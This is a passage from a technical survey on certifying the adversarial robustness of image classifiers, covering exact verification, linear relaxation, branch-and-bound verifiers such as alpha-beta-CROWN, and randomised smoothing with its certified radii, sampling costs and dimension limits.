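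With the tight ranges, the solver determined whether an MNIST network with 4,804 units was robust on each test image at l-infinity radius 0.1. Exactly 4.38% of the images were misclassified or had an adversarial example. A standard attack had found such failures on 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier certifier had proved only that the share was at most 5.82%. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images.

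The number of unstable units predicts the running time better than the size of the network does. Another MNIST network with the same 4,804 units, but different training, had an average of 546 unstable units per image instead of 121, and took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. A network with only 500 units was harder than either. With 20 minutes allowed per image, Tjeng and colleagues could establish only that this network was wrong or non-robust on between 14.4% and 30.8% of the images. For 372 images on which their solver ran out of time, an incomplete certifier had already found certificates. A complete method with a time limit is incomplete in practice, so it and another method can each certify inputs that the other misses.

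### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues argue that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can produce an output in a given range from inputs in a given range. Their proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

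1 − relu(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

for this clause. The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses, and the total can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause.

A network's inputs are real numbers, however, and setting p, q and r to 1/2 also gives 1. To exclude such values, Katz and colleagues add the expression relu(ε − p) + relu(p − 1 + ε) for each variable and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. But p = 1/2 gives 0, which the requirement allows, so setting every variable to 1/2 would appear to satisfy any list of three-part clauses.

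Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, find and repair flaws in this and another part of the proof, so the theorem stands. One way to fix the translation is to require the added expression to equal ε exactly, which only the values 0 and 1 satisfy when ε is below 1/2. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

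They also show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLU units is bounded, since one can try every combination of unit states and solve a linear problem for each. This is consistent with Czumaj and Sohler's result that three hidden nodes are enough for NP-hardness, because their inputs are bits and the difficulty comes from the number of bit combinations. With real-valued inputs, three units leave at most eight combinations of states to try.

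NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Tjeng and colleagues show that many real instances are manageable. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time certifier can guarantee a certified radius of at least a constant fraction of the true one.

### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

Faster certifiers compute a lower bound on the minimum instead of the minimum itself. The simplest method, interval bounds, goes through the network layer by layer and records the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. Consider the network

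relu(x + 1) − relu(x) + 0.5, for x between −1 and 1.

The unit relu(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and relu(x) lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which is too low for a certificate.

The network is robust, with a true minimum of 0.5 at x = −1. The interval bound is too low because it combines relu(x + 1) = 0, which occurs only at x = −1, with relu(x) = 1, which occurs only at x = 1.

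Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared dependence on x. It bounds the output of each unstable unit between two linear functions of the sum s entering the unit:

α·s ≤ relu(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range from l to u. In the example, relu(x + 1) is stable and equals x + 1. The unit relu(x) has l = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is (x + 1)/2. Since relu(x) enters the output with a minus sign, a lower bound on the output needs the upper line:

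output ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5.

This proves robustness, and the bound happens to be exact.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extends the calculation to many layers with an algorithm called CROWN. CROWN starts at the output and replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight. It then collects the terms and repeats the step layer by layer until it reaches a linear function of the input. The formula above gives that function's minimum. The ranges [l, u] for the hidden units can come from interval bounds or from running the same procedure on each hidden layer. CROWN also handles activation functions other than ReLU. For a network with more than 10,000 units, it took about a minute on one processor core.

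Each relaxed unit introduces some error, and the errors add up with depth. Marzari and colleagues give a toy network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Its output has a true minimum of −33, but the computed lower bound is −56 with interval bounds and −42 with linear relaxation (using α = 0 and interval ranges for the hidden units).

Interval bounds and linear relaxation are sound, assuming exact arithmetic, but incomplete. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small MNIST networks, the best l-infinity radius certified by the incomplete methods of the time was less than half the true radius.

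### Optimised slopes and branch-and-bound

The choice of the lower slope α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Consider

relu(x) − 0.5x + 0.25, for x between −1 and 1.

This equals 0.5|x| + 0.25, so the true minimum is 0.25. Since relu(x) has a plus sign, the bound now needs its lower line αx:

output ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.25 ≥ 0.25 − |α − 0.5|.

The proof fails with α = 0, which gives a bound of −0.25, and with α = 1. With α = 0.5 the bound is exactly 0.25, and any slope strictly between 0.25 and 0.75 is enough to prove robustness.

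Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so a certifier can search for good slopes and stop at any time without risking a false certificate. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for them by gradient ascent. According to its developers' description in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it optimises the ranges of the hidden units and the final bound together. It is built on the auto_LiRPA library, which Blohm and colleagues used to measure safe distances.

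Splitting the input range at zero also proves the example. If x ≤ 0, the unit is off and the output is −0.5x + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. If x ≥ 0, the unit is on and the output is 0.5x + 0.25, which is also at least 0.25. The two cases cover every x, and neither needs a relaxation.

Branch-and-bound applies such splits systematically. In the version that Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out, the verifier:

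1. computes a lower bound for the whole problem and stops if it is positive;
2. otherwise picks an unstable unit and creates two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off;
3. computes a bound for each subproblem, drops those with a positive bound and splits the others again;
4. declares the network robust when no subproblems remain.

The method is complete for ReLU networks because once all the units in a subproblem have fixed states, the network is linear there and the verifier can compute the minimum exactly. But the number of subproblems can reach 2^K for K unstable units, or about 10⁹⁰ when K is 300. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers rely on heuristics to choose splits and to discard subproblems that no input can satisfy.

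Splitting a unit does not automatically improve a bound computed by propagation. In the case x ≤ 0 above, linear relaxation replaces relu(x) with 0 and minimises −0.5x + 0.25 over the original interval from −1 to 1. The minimum is −0.25, at x = 1, which is outside this case.

The β-CROWN method, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) summarises, uses Lagrange multipliers to carry the constraint into the bound. Since x ≤ 0 in this case, adding βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the output:

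−0.5x + 0.25 ≥ (β − 0.5)x + 0.25.

At β = 0.5 the right-hand side is 0.25 for every x, so minimising over the original interval no longer loosens the bound. In a deep network the constraint applies to the sum entering a hidden unit. This constraint is harder to express as a restriction on the input, but the multiplier removes the need to do so. The verifier optimises the multipliers β along with the slopes α and processes many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor.

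### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

Better slopes cannot make linear relaxation exact. The tightest convex relaxation of a single unit, given only the range of its sum, is the triangle formed by y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and the upper line. (Letting a take any value from 0 to 1 in the mixed-integer encoding produces the same triangle.) In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that relaxations of this kind can give. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, these bounds did little to close the gap between the robustness that existing fast certifiers could prove and the upper limit on robustness found by attacks.

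An example with two inputs shows where the loss comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

2.5 − relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂).

The outputs of the two units never add up to more than 2, so the true minimum is 0.5. Each unit's input ranges from −2 to 2, and the upper lines are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. These add up to x₁ + 2, which reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, so the lower bound on the network's output is −0.5. Changing the lower slopes doesn't affect this bound, which uses only the upper lines. The bound is too low because the relaxation allows each unit to return 1.5 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where both actually return 1.

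There are three ways to get past this limit:

- **Branching.** If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first unit is off, the second is at most 2, and the output is at least 0.5. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the verifier has to split the second unit as well, and each of the resulting cases again gives at least 0.5.
- **Multi-neuron constraints.** The verifier adds the constraint relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2, which follows from considering both units together. Li and colleagues list the running time of such methods as anything from polynomial to exponential in the size of the network, depending on how many constraints they allow.
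- **Using more information about one unit.** Because x₁ is at most 1, relu(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, and relu(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. These two bounds add up to 2. They use the ranges of the unit's separate inputs, which the triangle ignores.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation that still treats each unit separately. Its fast version certified more inputs than the best possible triangle-based method. The barrier therefore applies to the widely used triangle relaxation, not to every method that handles units one at a time.

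The table shows the lower bounds that the different methods give for the three examples. Every method in it is sound in exact arithmetic.

| Method | Complete? | relu(x + 1) − relu(x) + 0.5 | relu(x) − 0.5x + 0.25 | 2.5 − relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | No | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| Linear relaxation, lower slope 0 | No | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Linear relaxation, best slope | No | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
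| Branch-and-bound | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Verifiers now combine these methods. α,β-CROWN uses branching and cutting planes (extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation), and passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver.

### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work makes exact verification faster without changing what it proves. Ren and colleagues observe that the bound usually rises with each split along a branch of the search tree. Their verifier therefore splits several units at once and searches for the point where the bound turns positive, instead of computing a bound after every split. This reduced the average verification time by 17–30% on 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound can also fall after a split, as α,β-CROWN's did at some point along 28% of the branches on one MNIST network.

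The α,β-CROWN team added a method called Clip-and-Verify in 2025. It removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the ranges of the hidden units. The team reports in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that it cut the running time by more than half on one type of problem, about the stability of control systems.

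Users usually want to verify many inputs, and most verifiers handle them one by one. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a verifier that handles several at a time. BaVerLy analyses each image's perturbation set separately up to an intermediate layer, then merges the sets for which the network performs similar computations. It waits until then because images with the same label become more alike in the later layers. Merging the sets at the input would not work, since even the two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in l-infinity distance, far more than a typical radius.

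If the merged proof succeeds, every input in the batch is robust. If it fails, BaVerLy analyses one suspect input separately and continues with the rest. The results remain sound and complete for each input. BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast as one-by-one verification on average, and in the best case it cut the time from 24 hours to 6.

Marzari and colleagues give up some certainty to get tighter bounds. They estimate the range of each hidden unit from random points in the perturbation set and use these estimates in the linear relaxation. In their toy network, replacing the interval ranges with the true ranges raises the lower bound from −42 to about −34.6, close to the true minimum of −33. They report certified radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, with at least 99% confidence.

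Sampled ranges may be too narrow. In the toy network, the sum entering one hidden unit can reach 22. If the highest sampled value were 15, the same calculation would give a lower bound of about −23.6, but the output can fall well below that. The method's basic guarantee uses the same arithmetic as the 300-input test. For example, 4,603 samples are enough to say with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the perturbation set exceeds the highest sampled value. Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value theory to estimate how far the true maximum may lie beyond the sampled one.

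In high dimensions that distance can be very large. If a unit gives equal weight to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, an attacker with an l-infinity radius of ε can move the unit's sum by 784ε, but the largest change in 4,603 uniform samples is typically about 60ε. We doubt that extrapolation from the samples can make up this difference, so we would treat these certificates as evidence about random perturbations and not as proofs against an attacker. Marzari and colleagues present the method as a complement to formal proofs, for cases that formal verifiers cannot settle.

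*BaB-prob* (2025) also deals with probabilities, but its bounds are sound. It uses branch-and-bound to verify claims about how likely a network is to behave correctly on random input. Such a proof would suit a user who is worried about sensor noise and does not want to rely on sampling.

### What a proof covers

A proof of robustness applies to one input. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that verifying a whole test set gives no guarantee for inputs outside it. A claim about the data in general requires combining proofs with sampling, for example by certifying every input in the 300-input test.

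The proof also covers only the perturbation set the user specified. If the set contains all images within l-infinity distance 0.03, the proof does not cover a photograph rotated by two degrees, because rotation can change individual pixels by much more than 0.03. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier accepts other sets, including some kinds of blurring, as long as linear inequalities can describe them, but someone still has to anticipate which changes are relevant.

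Within those limits, a sound proof does not require trusting whoever trained the network. At the certified input, it rules out even the cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, if the perturbation set includes the change that triggers the backdoor. An efficient certifier would fail to certify the backdoored network at vulnerable inputs, but it would usually fail on the clean network there too, so these failures do not make the backdoors detectable.

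The proof applies to a mathematical model of the network. The model usually computes with real numbers, but both the deployed network and the verifier round their results. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and corrects its equations when the accumulated error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues say this does not guarantee soundness. Ladner and colleagues note that two implementations of the same network can classify an input differently if it is very close to a boundary.

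Rounding can matter even far from a boundary if the weights are extreme. For example, for x between 0.6 and 1, the score relu(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ − 0.5 equals x − 0.5 in real arithmetic. This is at least 0.1, so a proof of robustness would be correct. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, x + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴ for every x in this range, so the computed score is −0.5. The deployed network would return the other label at every input that the proof covers.

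## Randomised smoothing

Exact proofs need the network's weights and become slow when many units are unstable. Randomised smoothing needs only label queries and works with networks of any size, because the user certifies a new classifier built from the old one. Call the original the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give when random noise disturbs the input:

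g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + noise) = c).

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each coordinate, with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. Lecuyer and colleagues used tools from data privacy to prove the first guarantee for such classifiers, under the name PixelDP. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) then found the largest radius that this kind of evidence can support.

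### The certified radius

Suppose that f, given noisy copies of x, returns label A with probability p_A and every other label with probability at most p_B, which is smaller. Then g returns A at every point within l2 distance

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 it is 0.64.

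To see why, imagine an opponent who designs f. Label A must have probability p_A when the noise is centred on x, but the opponent wants that probability to be as low as possible when the centre moves to x + δ. The best plan is to give label A to the points that lose the most probability in the move. How much a point gains or loses depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ. The opponent therefore gives A to everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and other labels to everything beyond it. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.)

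For the near side to have probability p_A, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. If δ has length r, the move brings the centre closer to the boundary by r, so

P(f returns A near x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of any rival label rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Label A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ, which rearranges to r < R. In the example with p_A = 0.9, moving the input by 0.3 leaves A with a probability of at least 75%.

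The radius R is tight because a worst-case classifier can have exactly the probabilities p_A and p_B at x and still have a smoothed label that changes just beyond R. Someone who knows only p_A and p_B cannot rule out that this is the real classifier, so they cannot guarantee a larger radius.

For a particular f, however, the smoothed classifier g may be far more robust than the certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier f on the real line that returns label B between −t and t and label A elsewhere. With σ = 1 and t = 0.66, f returns A for 51% of the noisy copies of 0, so the certified radius there is only 0.025. But noisy copies of any other point fall between −t and t even less often, so g returns A everywhere.

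For two-label linear classifiers, the radius is exact and smoothing does not change the classifier. For example, with σ = 2, the earlier rule 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 gives label 1 to about 88.5% of the noisy copies of the input (3, 2). The radius is therefore 2·Φ⁻¹(0.885) = 2.4, which is the distance to the boundary that we calculated from the weights.

### Certifying an input

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the user estimates it. Cohen and colleagues give this algorithm, where α is the permitted probability of error:

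1. Query f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Query f on n fresh noisy copies and count how many receive the guessed label.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound p on the probability of that label, valid with confidence 1 − α.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

The copies in step 2 must be fresh because the guessed label may have been the most common in step 1 by chance. If the guess is wrong, the label's true probability is at most 1/2, so the algorithm returns it with probability at most α.

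Step 4 sets p_B to 1 − p, the worst case, as if a single rival received all the remaining votes. This reduces the radius only a little when one rival gets most of those votes, which Cohen and colleagues found is usually the case. The reduction is larger when the remaining votes are spread out. If A has probability 0.6 and four rivals have 0.1 each, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.38 with the true p_B but only 0.13 with p_B set to 0.4.

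If all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n), because a less probable label would be given to all n copies with probability below α. The table gives the results for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Unanimous samples | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0015 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
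| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Certifying a radius of 2 takes about 218,000 samples that all receive the same label. More samples help even less when the vote is split. If 90% of the copies receive label A, 1,000 samples certify a radius of 0.56, 100,000 certify 0.63, and no number of samples would certify more than 0.64.

The user also needs a way to make predictions, since g(x) is unknown. A faster algorithm classifies perhaps 100 noisy copies of x and returns the most common label, or abstains if that label's lead over the runner-up could easily be due to chance. With probability at least 1 − α, it either abstains or returns g(x).

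An attacker can make the prediction algorithm abstain, because the certificate rules out a different label but not an abstention. A change slightly smaller than R can leave the top two labels almost tied, and the algorithm will then abstain most of the time. A user who needs an answer can claim a smaller radius. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, a label needs 67 votes to win a two-way contest, and a label with probability 0.8 has a more than 99% chance of getting them. Keeping the probability at 0.8 or above reduces the radius by 0.84σ, from 1.91 to 1.48.

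### Why label queries are enough

Smoothing avoids the impossibility results for label queries mainly because it certifies the smoothed classifier g instead of the original classifier f. A certifier for f has to rule out even a tiny region with a different label anywhere in the perturbation set. If noise almost never lands in such a region, the region has almost no effect on the vote that determines g's label. A certifier for g only has to estimate one probability, and the number of samples this takes does not depend on f or the number of coordinates.

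This explanation doesn't cover half-planes, which smoothing leaves unchanged. Computing their exact robust loss with a fixed number of queries is still impossible. The algorithm avoids this problem by certifying slightly less than the true radius, which leaves inputs very close to the limit undecided. It is therefore incomplete, though sound with probability 1 − α.

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 crosses a flat boundary 0.5 away from the input 16% of the time, whereas uniform samples from a 784-dimensional ball of radius 1 around the input almost never cross it. The noise changes each coordinate by about 0.5, so its length is about 14, far more than the radius it certifies. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same σ gives a length of about 194.

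Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, describe smoothing as a way to weaken the attacker, who can choose the centre of the noise but not which noisy copies f receives. A small shift in the centre barely changes the distribution of the copies.

The theorem assumes nothing about f except that it applies the same rule to every query, so it holds even if a malicious supplier has planted a cryptographic backdoor. Within the certified radius, no trigger can change the smoothed label. A supplier who runs the classifier on its own servers could violate the assumption by recognising a burst of noisy copies and answering them differently from ordinary queries.

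Smoothing also resembles a local Lipschitz filter. For any label, Φ⁻¹ of its probability under noise changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and the user needs only the classifier's output labels to obtain this bound.

### The first ImageNet results

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 network on noisy images and ran the certification procedure on 500 test images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows the smoothed classifier's accuracy and its certified accuracy at several l2 radii.

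| Noise σ | Accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the number of samples. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies no more than 3.81σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25. (A summary table in the paper pairs the 19% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but that must be a slip, because the limit at σ = 0.5 is 1.91.)

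Larger noise allows larger radii but makes more images unrecognisable to the network. The radii are small in any case. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value across its full range from 0 to 255, or change 1,000 values by 8 each.

### What the user gives up

Randomised smoothing lowers accuracy and also adds computing time. Each ImageNet certificate took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics processor. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 validation images in this way would take more than 1,500 processor-hours. Prediction is faster. With 100 noisy copies of each image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and the algorithm abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, a prediction took 15 seconds and the algorithm abstained on 1%.

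Much of the certification effort may be unnecessary. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that ten samples may be enough to show that an input cannot be certified at the desired radius. In other cases 100,000 samples are too few, and the user can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has used up the permitted error α.

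He proposes confidence sequences, which give a bound that is valid at every sample size at once. In one version, the user recomputes the bound whenever the number of samples reaches a power of two, 2^k, with an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to α over all k. After 1,024 unanimous samples at σ = 0.5, this lower bound certifies a radius of 1.14, compared with 1.24 for a sample size fixed in advance, but the user can keep sampling. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) instead uses a small preliminary sample to decide how many more each input needs.

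The third drawback is that a certificate can be false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a deterministic alternative, argues that a false-certificate rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it would take many more samples. We find the point about computing time more convincing than the one about error. For a unanimous vote, the number of samples needed for a given radius is proportional to ln(1/α), so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a billion only triples it. Alternatively, the user can keep 100,000 samples and accept a radius of 1.77 instead of 1.91.

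Another drawback of randomness is that two runs on the same input can give different answers. Reusing the same noise would prevent this but break the guarantee, because an attacker who knew the noise could search for an input on which the vote over those draws is wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues give a general procedure for making a randomised robust classifier deterministic while preserving its robustness. They test it on a defence that uses random filters inside the network, not on Gaussian smoothing.

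### Removing the noise before classification

Networks trained only on clean images do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. A user with only black-box access can't retrain the network. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, in which the user adds noise to the input, runs a separate denoiser to remove as much of it as possible, and submits the result to the classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier. The user doesn't have to trust the denoiser, since a bad one reduces the accuracy and the radii but cannot produce a false guarantee.

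Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models learn to predict the noise in noisy images, and generate images by removing noise step by step. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the method finds the step whose noise level corresponds to σ, rescales the image to match, and subtracts all the predicted noise at once. Removing the noise step by step would be slower and would let errors accumulate. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses the same existing diffusion model and BEiT classifier as Carlini and colleagues. The classifier labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

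The denoised image differs from the clean one by the error in the predicted noise, multiplied by the noise level. To fine-tune the classifier, Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore draw random noise for each training image, adjust it to make the denoised image harder to classify, and train on the result.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. The figures for DensePure, a 2022 method that denoises in several steps and takes votes, come from *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026).

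| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier unchanged | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |
| DensePure, 2022 | not given | 67.0% | 42.2% | not given |

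DensePure's listed figures at radii 1.0 and 2.0 are higher than those of Hedayatnia and colleagues, who describe their results as the new state of the art. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their five-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning at radius 1.0 amounts to five images. A black-box user can't fine-tune the classifier, so the row with the unchanged classifier best indicates what such a user could achieve.

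On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 46.6% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 22% for Cohen and colleagues. At radius 0.25, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 69.6%, less than the 74.9% for SmoothAdv, an older method that trains the base classifier on adversarial examples and uses no denoiser. Denoising seems to help most at large radii.

Diffusion models make randomised smoothing much slower. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* reports 3 minutes per image for plain smoothing, 26 for the method of Carlini and colleagues and 36 for DensePure. At 36 minutes each, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 30,000 hours.

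*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying 81% of CIFAR-10 images at an l1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29% for the best earlier method in its comparison, and nearly ten times as fast. We would not treat these figures as equivalent to the ones in the table, because the method calculates the noise's effect on a linear approximation of the network. A smoothing guarantee needs a lower bound on how often the real network returns the label, and an approximation gives such a bound only if its error is bounded. The reported accuracy also falls by only five points between radii 0.5 and 3.0, which is surprisingly little.

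### The dimension barriers

Gaussian smoothing certifies l2 distance, but much of the work on adversarial examples uses l-infinity. Changing each of d coordinates by ε moves the input by ε√d in l2, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of R/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so the radius of 1.91 shrinks to 0.005, or little more than one of the 255 brightness levels.

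No other noise distribution does much better. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) consider noise that guarantees an l-infinity radius ε for every base classifier, at all inputs where the top label leads by more than some gap in probability. They prove that the variance of this noise must grow in proportion to ε²·d in at least 99% of the d coordinates.

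The argument is that the distribution of noisy copies must stay similar under every permitted change. Otherwise, some base classifier could detect the difference, and its smoothed label could flip. The l-infinity ball contains at least d/2 changes at right angles to each other, each with an l2 length of about ε√d. Keeping the distributions similar under a change of that length requires variance of order ε²·d in its direction. Summing over the d/2 directions and dividing by the number of coordinates gives the required average variance per coordinate, which is also of order ε²·d. Gaussian noise already achieves this growth rate, so converting the l2 radius is close to the best that smoothing can do.

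Certifying robustness to a change of 8 brightness levels in every value of an ImageNet photograph requires an l2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the noise level σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel value. CIFAR-10 images are smaller and need a radius of only 1.74, but the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues was only 14% at a radius of 1.5.

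*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same 1/√d rate for a broad family of noise distributions that are independent across coordinates. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct label.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies the term "curse of dimensionality" to l2 as well, citing a bound by Wu and colleagues with a factor of 5/√d. This is misleading for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, because the bound's other factor, the radius of a ball that contains most of the noise, grows like σ√d. The two factors cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ in any number of dimensions.

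Larger images can tolerate more noise if the extra pixels are redundant, but the l-infinity barrier still applies. Cohen and colleagues consider a classifier that averages each two-by-two block of pixels and passes the smaller image to an existing smoothed classifier. Averaging four independent disturbances halves their standard deviation, so σ can double without changing the vote, which doubles the l2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the l-infinity radius stays the same.

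Another approach is to collect more information than one probability. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists double sampling and reducing the number of dimensions before smoothing as possible solutions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions an algorithm that gets a larger radius by computing many statistics of the base classifier, but it is 100 times slower. The barriers concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so they do not limit methods that use the classifier's weights.

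### Certifying thousands of inputs

The error probability α applies to each run of the certification algorithm. With α = 0.001, a user who certifies 10,000 inputs should expect up to ten false certificates and cannot tell which ones they are. Even with 1,000 inputs, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 63%.

This hardly affects the certified accuracy on a test set. Suppose the algorithm certifies the correct label at the stated radius for a share s of m inputs. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy is at least

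[s − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α).

With 500 images, s = 49% and α = ρ = 0.001, this gives 48.0%. The choice of images matters more, because Hoeffding's inequality allows an error of six percentage points at 95% confidence when 500 images are used to represent all future data.

A user who needs every certificate to be correct can divide α by the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs and a total error probability of 0.001, each run uses α = 10⁻⁷. At σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 100,000 samples certifies a radius of 1.80, compared with 1.91 at α = 0.001.

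False certificates also tend to overstate the radius only slightly. Suppose f returns label A for exactly 90% of noisy copies and σ = 0.5, so the theorem supports a radius of 0.641. With 100,000 samples, the algorithm reports a radius above 0.641 at most once in a thousand runs, and above 0.65 less than once in a billion.

These figures assume one run per input. Certifying the same input ten times and keeping the largest radius raises the maximum error probability from 0.1% to about 1%. If an attacker can resubmit an input until the algorithm issues a certificate, the user should limit the number of attempts or divide α among them.

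## Experiments on networks trained to be certifiable

Smoothing certifies a wrapped version of an existing classifier. The alternative is to train a new network whose own labels are easy to prove robust.

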